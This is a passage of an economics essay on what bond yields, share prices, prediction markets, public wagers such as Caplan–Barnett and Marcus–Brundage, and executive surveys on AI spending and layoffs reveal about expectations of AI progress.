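Greater uncertainty would lower interest rates too, but if investors are unsure about growth in every future year, their uncertainty adds up, so distant rates should fall more than nearer ones. If γ is 2 and the standard deviation of long-run growth rises from 1 point to 1.5, the expected rate for the eleventh year falls by only 0.025 points, while the average rate for years 11 to 20 falls by 0.25 points. The actual declines were about the same at every horizon, which is good evidence against the uncertainty explanation, provided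 that the model is roughly right about how investors think.

AI might also move income to people who save more of it. If $1 trillion a year went to business owners who save 40% instead of workers who save 5%, yearly saving would rise by $350 billion, and interest rates would fall as the owners looked for ways to invest the money. Caballero's model of the AI boom works this way. In a related model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. If either model is right, yields can fall while optimism about AI rises.

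Another explanation for the fall in yields, proposed by Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, is that faster growth would increase tax revenue and make it easier for the American government to repay its debt. This explanation looks weaker than the one based on saving. The price of insurance against an American default barely changed around releases. Corporate yields also fell, and the gap between corporate and government yields did not widen after the "faster" releases, as it should have if only government debt had become safer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because AI news could have made companies safer at the same time.

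None of this explains why yields didn't rise around the 13 "slower" releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the "faster" ones. This is plausible, but that probability has been above 95% since autumn 2023, so nearly all of the difference comes from the first few releases.

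### Open models and the size of the effect

All the models in the main sample are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared them with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell around the releases of closed models but rose around those of open ones.

The difference fits the explanation based on saving. A closed model can earn large profits for its owners, whereas an open one pushes prices down and spreads the gains among users, who then have less reason to save. Under the simple theory, rising yields also fit a more worrying interpretation, that investors think open models make a catastrophe more likely because nobody can withdraw them once people have copies. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 release dates from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were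 open at the time, they still found falling yields around "faster" releases, but with less statistical confidence.

The total size of the effect is also puzzling. Over 30 releases, the simple model's estimates add up to a drop of 1.47 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Because a probability can't fall below zero, the second estimate would mean that investors initially put that chance at 2.93% a year or more, which is at least about 26% per decade. It is hard to believe that they thought an extreme outcome was that likely before ChatGPT existed.

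Long-term real rates also rose over the period. If AI releases lowered them by almost 3 points, other news must have raised them by about 4. Many of the declines were probably temporary instead. The study covers only the six weeks after each release, and if yields drift back after that, multiplying the average fall by 30 treats temporary declines as permanent.

### Why share prices are even harder to interpret

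Chow and colleagues give several reasons to be careful about using AI companies' share prices to measure optimism about AI. Shares are worthless if AI kills everyone, so hopes and fears about AI partly cancel out in their price. Governments might seize the profits from a very powerful system, or the company that earns them might not be publicly traded. Even the prospect of faster economic growth can lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits.

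If dividends grow at the same rate g as the economy and investors require a return of r, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. With no risk, a time preference of 3% and a γ of 2, raising growth from 2% to 3% raises r from 7% to 9%, and the share falls from 20 times its dividend to about 17. If γ is 0.5 instead, r rises only from 4% to 4.5%, and the share rises from 50 times its dividend to about 67. Economists disagree about whether γ is above or below 1, so they can't say in general whether expectations of faster growth should raise or lower share prices.

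Halperin's interviewer, David Beckworth, gave an example from February 2026. An essay by Citrini, written as if in June 2028, described AI replacing office workers so quickly that consumer spending collapsed. Share prices fell around the time the essay spread, and some people blamed it. If they were right, shares fell because investors took rapid AI progress more seriously.

The price of AI shares also depends on who stands to lose from AI, since those people may pay extra for the shares as a hedge, as households do in Chen's model. A simpler example shows how much this can distort an implied probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI boom within ten years. An AI share will pay $300 if the boom happens and $100 if it doesn't, while a bond will pay $100 either way. The people who set prices have relative risk aversion (γ) of 2 and no time preference. A dollar in the boom is worth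 four times as much to them as a dollar otherwise if the boom would halve their income, but only a quarter as much if it would double their income.

| Effect of the boom on those who set prices | Price of the AI share | Yearly interest rate | Chance of a boom that prices seem to imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves their income | $210 | −2.6% | 31% |
| No change | $120 | 0% | 10% |
| Doubles their income | $97.50 | 0.8% | 3% |

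The last column shows the probability an observer would infer by assuming that a dollar is worth the same in every future. The true probability is 10% in each row, but the estimates range from 3% to 31%. In the first row, fear of the boom makes AI shares expensive and the interest rate low. News that made such a boom more likely would both raise AI share prices and lower bond yields.

So far, the data on releases don't show this combination. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent response in Nvidia's shares or in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, even around the "faster" releases. Share prices move so much from day to day that the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A theoretical objection to the hedging explanation is that wealthy people own most shares, and many of them expect to gain from AI. If they set the price, the last row of the table is closer to the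 truth, and AI shares are cheaper than an optimistic forecast would suggest.

### Futures in which money is useless

Market prices contain very little information about futures in which nobody can use money. If two bonds pay on the same date and both would be worthless in such a future, a change in the probability of that future changes both prices by the same proportion. For example, suppose two bonds would be worth $60 and $75 if money were certain to remain usable. They are worth $48 and $60 if there is a 20% chance that money will be useless, and $54 and $67.50 if the chance is 10%. The cheaper bond costs 80% as much as the other in every case.

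Andrews and Farboodi use this fact to test whether changing fears of extinction, or hopes of abundance, could alone explain their results. They compared ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-protected ones due on the same date. Around releases, ordinary bonds with maturities of nine years or more rose in price relative to protected ones, though this change was only marginally significant. Something else must therefore have changed too, and most likely investors came to expect lower inflation in the long run.

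Traders also have a weak incentive to correct prices that ignore the chance that money will become useless. Suppose an investor sees a 50% chance that money will be useless in 30 years, while everyone else sees none. She values a 30-year bond at half its market price, so she borrows some of these bonds and sells them. If other investors come to agree with her next year, the price falls by almost half and she makes a large profit that she can still spend. If they never do, she either loses money because the bonds pay out or makes a gain that is worthless because money is useless.

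She could instead save less and spend more now, as Chow and colleagues suggest, and benefit even if no one else ever agrees with her. That would also push interest rates up a little, but it would take a great many people like her, or a few extremely rich ones, to noticeably raise the American government's borrowing rate.

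## Wagers and prediction markets on AI progress

Bond and share prices respond to so many things that an observer has to guess which changes involve AI. A wager is easier to interpret because the two sides must agree on an event, a deadline and how to settle the result. It also discourages exaggeration, since whoever is wrong loses money. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Many people read a price of 6 cents as a 6% probability.

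In October 2026, prices on Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, implied a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) argued that the figure carries weight because traders had real money at risk. This is partly true, but a price also depends on how much money each trader has and how long they must wait for a payout.

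### What the size of a stake reveals

Suppose a contract costs q dollars and a trader thinks it will pay $1 with probability p. If she stakes a fraction f of her money, her wealth is multiplied by 1 − f + f/q if the event happens and by 1 − f if it doesn't. To make her money grow as fast as possible over many such bets, she should maximise

p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

which gives

f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

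In 1956, John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, published a rule for how much of a bankroll to stake on a bet. Under this rule, someone who believes an event has a 60% chance of happening, and can pay 40 cents for a contract that returns $1 if it does, should stake a third of her bankroll. That fraction is the 20-cent gap between her estimate and the price, divided by the 60-cent profit on a winning contract. If she has $3,000, she stakes $1,000 and ends up with $4,500 if the event happens or $2,000 if it doesn't.

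The Kelly rule suits someone whose risk aversion, the γ of the interest rate formula, is 1. At a price of 40 cents, any of these traders would stake $1,000:

| Belief | Risk aversion | Bankroll |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | $1,200 |
| 60% | 1 | $3,000 |
| 60% | 2 | $6,000 |
| 45% | 1 | $12,000 |

An observer who sees only the $1,000 learns that the trader probably thinks the event more than 40% likely, and not much else.

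Wealth also affects the market price. If all traders follow the Kelly rule, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by their money. Two equally rich traders who put an event's probability at 8% and 16% will trade at 12 cents. If the first has three times as much money as the second, the same beliefs produce a price of 10 cents.

Refusing a bet reveals even less about what a person believes. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe a wager offered to Elon Musk on whether AGI would exist by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies' claims, made the first offer, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Musk did not reply. He may have doubted his own forecast, or he may have seen little reason to risk public embarrassment for a sum that was trivial to him.

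### Why a distant price is not a probability

At 5% interest, $1 in ten years is worth about 61 cents today, so nobody should pay more than that for a ten-year contract, even one certain to pay. Someone who thinks the event is 60% likely should pay at most 37 cents.

We can't correct for this by dividing every price by 0.61, because people who bet against the event have to wait too. They buy a "No" contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, and the two buyers together normally put up the full dollar at the start. If each pays 50 cents, the Yes buyer does better than a savings account only if the event's chance is above 81%, and the No buyer only if it is below 19%. Anyone whose estimate falls in between would expect to earn more from the savings account. On a one-year contract, that range is only 47.5% to 52.5%. An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on the money it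 holds.

Waiting for a payout discourages traders even when the money isn't real. In 2022, a user of the play-money site Manifold bet the probability on a question due to settle in 2025 down from 58% to 40%. He called the bet a steal, but complained in a forum comment that it would mostly lock up his money. Manifold considered offering interest-free loans or charging a fee on idle balances.

Long-term bets can cost participants the returns their stakes would have earned elsewhere. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* illustrates this with a bet that Warren Buffett made in 2008 with the fund manager Ted Seides, on whether an index fund would beat a group of hedge funds over ten years. The stakes, which were for charity, were originally $640,000. A share in Buffett's company rose from $110,400 at the end of 2007 to $244,121 in February 2017, so the same money invested in those shares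 would have grown to about $1.4 million.

Traders also lose money to the gap between buying and selling prices. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* listed a 66% chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. A Yes contract cost 68.3 cents and a No contract 37.3 cents, so a pair that was certain to pay $1 cost $1.056. Only someone who thought the chance was above 68.3% or below 62.7% had a reason to trade. The gap matters more for unlikely outcomes. For a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, listed at 7%, traders needed to think the chance was above 11.1% or below 3.2%.

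### Betting on a future in which money is useless

A person who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they are right. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first and the believer to repay more later if the world survives. In 2017, Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 2030.

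Suppose Yudkowsky and Caplan both value $129 in 2030 as much as $100 in 2017, which corresponds to 2% annual interest, provided the world still exists. Let d be the probability that it doesn't. The $200 repayment is then worth (1 − d) × 200/1.29 in 2017 dollars, which equals $100 when d is about 35%. Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks d is higher than that, and Caplan expects to gain if he thinks it is lower.

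The sceptic has to trust the believer to save enough to repay a debt he doesn't expect to fall due. The believer might also get better terms from a bank, where an ordinary 2% loan would require him to repay only $129. Chow and colleagues recommend the same strategy to anyone who thinks interest rates are too low.

Another approach is to settle the bet while money is still useful. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered Yudkowsky a bet on whether the economy would grow rapidly for several years before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky would win as soon as a catastrophe looked close, for example if growth jumped from below 10% to 50% within a year. Christiano found this unsatisfying because the conditions were somewhat arbitrary and Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

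### Choosing who grades the exam

Caplan made another bet after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan explains that he thought at least 95% of new technologies fail to live up to their promises. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, bet him $500 that an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Barnett chooses the AI, Caplan grades it as he would a student, and another economist hears appeals. Barnett paid his $500 at the start, on terms adjusted for expected inflation.

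About three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, above the 60 needed for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that base rates had been a poor guide but did not concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. GPT-4 might have done well because it had seen the exam in training. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan then tested it on an exam from autumn 2023, and it scored 74 when an A required 50.

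Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, gave GPT-4 questions from his own final exams, and *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports a score of 4 out of 90. If the bet had named Landsburg's exams, the early evidence would have favoured Caplan. The bet runs until 2029, but within its first year Barnett was far ahead on the exams it does name.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold technology forecasts, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, tried to avoid such arguments with detailed rules. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), they staked $20,000 for charity on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges chat by text with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. Under the conditions in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer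 must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Chatbots can fool strangers in a five-minute chat, but that doesn't meet these conditions.

Kurzweil's bet is still open. In October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on Metaculus, gave him an 85% chance of winning. A similar Metaculus question asked when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The median answer was May 2029, which implies a chance only a little above 50% by the end of 2029. Neither group had money at stake, so the difference of about 30 percentage points must come from the wording or from who answered.

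### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, including understanding a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

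At these odds, Brundage needs to be 91% sure of winning to expect to break even on average, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance that AI will fall short. Both rightly warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The stakes are smaller than they look, because each man has pledged to donate his sum even if he wins, and the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human help. AI can fail only two of the ten, so Brundage can't win unless it succeeds at one of these three. A panel of judges will decide which tasks count as done, and may accept one that nobody has tried if AI could do it with about $1 million of compute and ten weeks of work. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to another task, converting arbitrary proofs into a form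 that software can check. The two sides narrowed it to 20 papers that build on mathematics already in software libraries, and the AI must convert all 20.

Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance in January 2025, based on only 54 forecasters. If that forecast was right, his expected loss was more than $16,000. But that forecast predates the faster progress in pretraining and two years of new models, so it is a poor guide to his chances now.

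### The Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. They staked no money. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced models that had solved five of the six problems, and Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. A Manifold market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had stood at 45% about a week before the announcements.

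Several choices of wording could have reversed this result:

- The public challenge on which they based the bet required developers to release the AI openly before the contest. Yudkowsky objected in advance that this was a "foolish little real-world obstacle". With that rule, Google's and OpenAI's unreleased models would not have counted. The two people in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* dropped the same condition.
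- Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. In 2025, no AI solved problem 6. In 2024, Google's systems did, but Christiano's definition made problem 3 the hardest whenever it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and the AI failed problem 3.
- Christiano was predicting an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had at one point said "by end of 2025". Christiano would have raised his estimate to 10% if developers could attempt the 2025 problems until December.

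Luck mattered too. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the contest usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one. The five problems AI solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and they earned just enough points for gold. With a typical set of problems, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano would then have won the bet.

### A crash that did not come

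Careless thresholds can make a bet almost irrelevant to the disagreement behind it. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager between two forum writers, Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch. Ellen pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 and receives $25,000 if there is one, so he breaks even if the chance of a crash is about 17%. A crash requires at least two of three events: OpenAI's yearly revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion.

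Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 42 times its threshold for the full year, and OpenAI is also far above its threshold. Abramovitch has therefore effectively won, whatever happens to Nvidia. Ellen would have lost even if AI shares had fallen by half, because the terms don't include share prices. The result shows that revenue did not collapse, but it doesn't show that investors paid sensible prices.

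### Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket

Traders on the two big exchanges put far more money into short-term questions than long-term ones. By June 2026, they had exchanged $1.82 million of contracts on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of that month. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* had attracted only $78,000 from 504 traders. Only about $9,000 was available to trade against in that market, so one person could have moved the price a long way.

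That contract is also a poor measure of technical progress, because it pays out if OpenAI announces AGI, and OpenAI could announce it early for publicity or build it without announcing it. In late 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of an announcement during 2026 at 11% to 15%, according to The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI*. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* has listed Kalshi's contract at 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Metaculus gave a 96% chance of human–machine parity before 2040, which doesn't conflict with Kalshi's 44% because the Metaculus question concerns ability and allows ten more years.

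Kalshi traders and a panel of eight experts disagreed about which company will lead a coding test called LiveBench on 31 December 2026. In August, traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic, whose model was then in first place, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The panel gave Anthropic a median chance of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. Someone who trusted the panel could have bought No on Anthropic at about 40 cents with a 65% chance of winning, and the Kelly rule would have set the stake at about 42% of their money.

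The traders may have given too much weight to the current ranking. Seven of the eight experts thought a new OpenAI coding model was the most likely cause of a change before the deadline, and the panel estimated a 9.5% chance that a company without a Kalshi contract would win. But eight people are a small sample, and one disagreement isn't enough to tell which method is better.

Prices can also move quickly for reasons that have little to do with the long-term trend. In mid-October, 商傳媒 reported that Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* uses a public leaderboard to settle a similar question and breaks any remaining tie alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI if the two were still tied. A data centre developer can learn very little about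 demand in 2028 from such a market.

Contracts on release dates have a different problem, insider trading. Traders had bet nearly $10 million on one OpenAI release, and The Information reports that companies were trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Insiders make prices more accurate, but they win money from other traders, who may then stop trading.

### Whether money makes forecasts more accurate

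Researchers have mostly compared paid and unpaid forecasts on questions about sport and politics. In a 2004 paper, Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a real-money market with a play-money market on 208 American football games and found them about equally accurate. Rosenbloom and Notz found in 2006 that real-money markets were more accurate on questions outside sport, which suggests that real money helps when good information is harder to find.

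In a larger experiment that Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2017, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events. The researchers randomly assigned some to a play-money market and asked others for probabilities, which they scored. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But forecasters working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for systematic errors in confidence. The teams' advantage was largest in the early stages of long-running questions. Nobody in the market could lose real money, so the experiment shows the value of good scoring and averaging but doesn't test the effect of betting cash.

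There is also a mathematical reason to think scores can replace stakes. Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky had each had $1,000 and used the Kelly rule to bet at a price of 12 cents. Christiano would have staked $333 against a gold medal and Yudkowsky $45 on it. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky would have had $1,333 and Christiano $667, a ratio of two to one. Without one, Christiano would have been ahead by about 1.1 to one. These ratios match the ratios of the probabilities they gave to each outcome, 16% to 8% for gold and 92% to 84% for no gold. A logarithmic score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities given to what happened, would reward them in the same proportions. Christiano used this method when he said Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, meaning a factor of two, if AI won gold.

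Scoring forecasts also avoids some defects of markets, since a rich forecaster doesn't count for more than a poor one and nobody has to leave money idle for ten years. Markets still have an advantage when the best-informed people wouldn't answer a survey for free, or when a few forecasters have much better information than the rest and want to bet heavily on it. Those advantages are largest in a busy market that settles soon. For a question about AI in 2035, a scored forecast is probably better, as long as the forecasters care about a score they won't receive for nine years.

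## How companies that use AI act on what they expect

Most companies don't build AI or place bets on it, but they act on their forecasts when they decide which AI tools to buy and whom to hire or dismiss. Their purchases have mostly been small and easy to cancel. Dismissals are much harder to undo, and some companies have dismissed workers before AI could do their work.

### What companies buy

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). About 59% of the companies had spent money on AI in 2025 and 85% expected to in 2026, but the amounts were small. The median planned budget for 2026 was $300,000 at companies with at least 500 employees and $12,500 at smaller ones. Median spending per employee was $258 at the larger companies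 and $357 at the smaller ones.

Of the executives, 183 answered a follow-up question about what the money would buy. According to the survey's *Internet Appendix*, smaller companies expected to spend 65% of it on subscriptions, services and training, 24% on developing their own systems and 7% on hardware. For larger companies, the shares were 54%, 31% and 13%.

A company risks little by subscribing to AI tools. Suppose an employee costs $70,000 a year and her AI tools cost $357. A 3% gain in her productivity would be worth $2,100, so the tools are worth buying if the chance of that gain is above 17%. The company can also cancel next year. An executive who is 20% sure of the benefit and one who is 90% sure should both subscribe, so the number of companies that subscribe is weak evidence of how fast companies expect AI to improve.

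Money spent on custom systems is harder to recover, especially if they lack what Tewari calls modularity.

Chief executives report much larger commitments than finance chiefs do. In *U.S. CEOs Sustain AI Investments and Pursue M&A Amidst Subdued Confidence* (2026), a survey of 100 chief executives by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, 78% said that AI would take at least 5% of their 2026 capital budget. Among the larger companies in the finance chiefs' survey, only about 12% planned AI spending equal to at least 5% of their capital expenditure, even with subscriptions included. KPMG's companies are bigger, with revenue above $500 million, and their chief executives may have counted ordinary software projects that contain some AI. The finance chiefs gave dollar amounts, which are probably a better guide to the typical company.

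### What executives expected and what they got

On average, the finance chiefs thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a further 3.0% in 2026. They also estimated AI's effects on revenue and employment, and subtracting the second from the first gives another measure of productivity. If AI raises revenue by 1.5% and cuts employment by 0.3%, for example, revenue per worker rises by about 1.8%. By this measure, the gain was only 0.6% in 2025, with 1.8% expected in 2026.

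Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay, because companies become more productive before they earn more. They note that the gains executives perceived in 2025 match the revenue gains they expected in 2026. But the 2026 figures were forecasts, so the match shows only that executives expected a delay. John Graham, one of the researchers, was more skeptical, telling Fortune that the productivity gains executives were seeing were more of a wish than a fact.

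The averages also don't show how many companies saw no gain. The appendix puts the median revenue-based gain at zero both in 2025 and in the forecasts for 2026. The paper's main text gives median gains for 2026 of 1.62% for smaller companies and 2.41% for larger ones, but these appear to be averages, since together they produce the overall average of 1.8%.

The expected job losses were small too. Larger companies thought AI would reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller ones expected a rise of 0.08%. Scaled up to the whole economy, the answers imply about 502,000 fewer jobs, or less than 0.4% of the workforce, with a margin of error of about 240,000. Half the companies said AI would not replace any roles. The executives expected a bigger change in the kind of work people do, with the share of employees in routine clerical jobs falling by more than two percentage points by 2028.

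These forecasts deserve some trust because the finance chiefs' earlier year-ahead forecasts of sales, prices, wages and costs, averaged by industry, came close to what happened. But the finance chiefs have no such record on AI. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI slowed American job growth by about 16,000 a month over a year, or 192,000 in total. That is well under half of what the finance chiefs expected for 2026, although the two periods differ.

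### Hiring and dismissal as commitments

A company that hires someone cannot recover the money it spent on recruitment and training if AI takes over the job. Suppose this costs $20,000, and the new employee then earns the company $10,000 a year more than her pay. If the job lasts five years, the company gains $30,000. If AI takes over after one year, it loses $10,000. With these two possible outcomes, hiring is worthwhile unless the company thinks the chance of AI taking over after one year is above 75%. If recruitment and training cost $40,000, that threshold falls to 25%. Expectations about AI should therefore affect hiring first in jobs that take a long time to learn.

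Dismissing someone because AI might soon do her job is harder to justify. If she costs $60,000 a year and does work worth $70,000, dismissing her a year early loses the company $10,000. The company can still dismiss her next year if AI can do the job by then, and if it can't, a company that dismissed her early also has to recruit and train a replacement. Waiting is better in both cases, unless dismissals take a long time to arrange or the company urgently needs the cash.

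Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, report on a survey of executives which suggests that some companies are cutting jobs because of what AI might soon be able to do. In a related report, covered in HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, they advise against both dismissals and hiring freezes until AI delivers actual value. This is good advice about dismissals but too strict about hiring, because a company that needs three years to recover the cost of training someone has to consider what AI will be able to do by then.

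Start-ups seem to have moved especially fast. Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026) quotes a study that found that start-ups whose work was more exposed to generative AI cut jobs within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior and implementation roles. They also became more productive and grew faster, which suggests that at least some of the cuts reflected what AI could already do. New companies made up for the lost jobs, so total employment did not change. A start-up running out of money also has less reason than a large company to keep staff while it waits to see how AI develops.

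### Why one survey finds 9% and another 99%

Executives' answers about AI and job cuts vary widely between surveys. In KPMG's survey, 9% of chief executives attributed expected cuts to AI. NDTV reported that 99% of senior executives surveyed by Mercer, a consulting firm, expected AI to lead to job losses.

| Who answered | What the figure counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chief executives of large American companies | Expect staff cuts and attribute them to AI | Next year | 9% |
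| Chief executives worldwide | Plan AI-related cuts in some areas | Next two to five years | 35% |
| American finance chiefs | Name roles that AI has replaced or will replace | Past and future | 44% |
| 825 senior executives worldwide | Expect AI to lead to at least some cuts | Next two years | 99% |

The second row comes from a larger KPMG survey in summer 2025. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) compares it with the newer one. A longer horizon could account for most of the difference between KPMG's two figures. If every company had a 9% chance each year of deciding to cut jobs because of AI, 17% would have done so within two years and 38% within five. But 17% is still far below Mercer's two-year figure, so most of the gap between Mercer's and KPMG's results must come from the wording of the questions.

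Mercer's phrase, as given in Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), is "at least some headcount reduction", which covers even a company that expects to cut one job. KPMG's 9% seems to count companies that expect to shrink overall because of AI, since another 55% expected AI to increase their hiring and 36% expected no net change, which adds up to 100%. Suppose a company plans to replace 70 clerks with AI and hire 200 engineers to run it. Its chief executive could truthfully tell Mercer that AI will lead to job cuts and tell KPMG that AI will increase hiring.

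Mercer and KPMG also surveyed different people. News reports described Mercer's respondents as chief executives, but they included other senior executives. Mercer surveyed 16 countries or regions, while KPMG surveyed only Americans. Both firms sell advice on reorganising work around AI, so neither is disinterested. The finance chiefs' survey is more useful because its respondents estimated how many jobs would go. A 0.7% reduction at the company with 10,000 employees is 70 jobs, a small change that would still justify answering yes to Mercer's question.

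Executives also expect to reorganise their staff much more than dismiss them. In Mercer's *Investors say companies combining human and AI capabilities gain a competitive advantage* (2026), 65% of executives expected to retrain or redeploy between 11% and 30% of their staff within two years because of AI. But two-thirds of the chief executives KPMG surveyed said they had an initial view of how AI would change jobs but had not yet redefined any roles.

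### Whether AI is the real reason

A company that cuts staff because sales are weak may prefer to say that AI has made it more efficient. Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls this "AI washing". Companies also expect to make cuts for reasons other than AI. In KPMG's survey, more than a fifth of the chief executives expected to reduce staff in some areas, and fewer than half of those gave AI as the reason.

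Timing is another reason to doubt that AI caused the weak market for entry-level jobs. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring conditions for entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and that nearly half of the eventual 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his colleagues think rising interest rates and cuts at technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic are more likely causes. They are probably right about 2022, when companies had little AI that could replace workers. Their argument is weaker for cuts made in 2026, because AI agents can now do far more of the work.

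Executives would have a clear motive for AI washing if it raised share prices. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* says that it does, and that technology executives describe layoffs with this in mind. But Mark Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, found little sign that share prices benefit. Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. The average share price response to AI layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of the announcements had a negative or negligible effect. Some shares did jump, including those of the payments company Block, and executives may remember those cases better. The near-zero average also doesn't rule out that shares do better when a company attributes a layoff to AI than when it gives a gloomier explanation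 for the same layoff.

Ma found a third kind of layoff, in which companies dismissed staff to free up money before investing in AI. AI is the real reason for these layoffs, even if it cannot do any of the dismissed employees' work. Such a company is making a large commitment to AI, but its layoffs are not a forecast that AI will soon replace those particular jobs.

Managers' optimistic statements do little to distinguish these cases. Ma's team also analysed about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls. Managers were consistently positive about AI, but how positive they were had no significant relationship to their companies' productivity.

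### Cuts that companies regretted

Some companies have had to hire again after cutting too far. SC Lawyers Weekly cites Klarna, a payments company that cut 700 customer service roles, saw quality decline and started hiring again, and IBM, which reversed course after automating much of its human resources work. These are well-known cases from an opinion article, so they show that reversals happen but not how often. An international survey from April 2025, also quoted in *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, found that 55% of businesses that had dismissed people because of AI admitted making wrong decisions. Those decisions could range from dismissing one person too many to closing a department the company still needed.

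Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but that the reductions did not correlate with higher returns. The 80% is high partly because Gartner chose companies that had already tried or adopted AI agents or other automation, according to Fox News' *AI layoffs may be backfiring on companies*. The lack of correlation does not prove that the cuts were useless, because companies with disappointing AI projects may have dismissed people to save money, which would hide any benefit of the cuts elsewhere.

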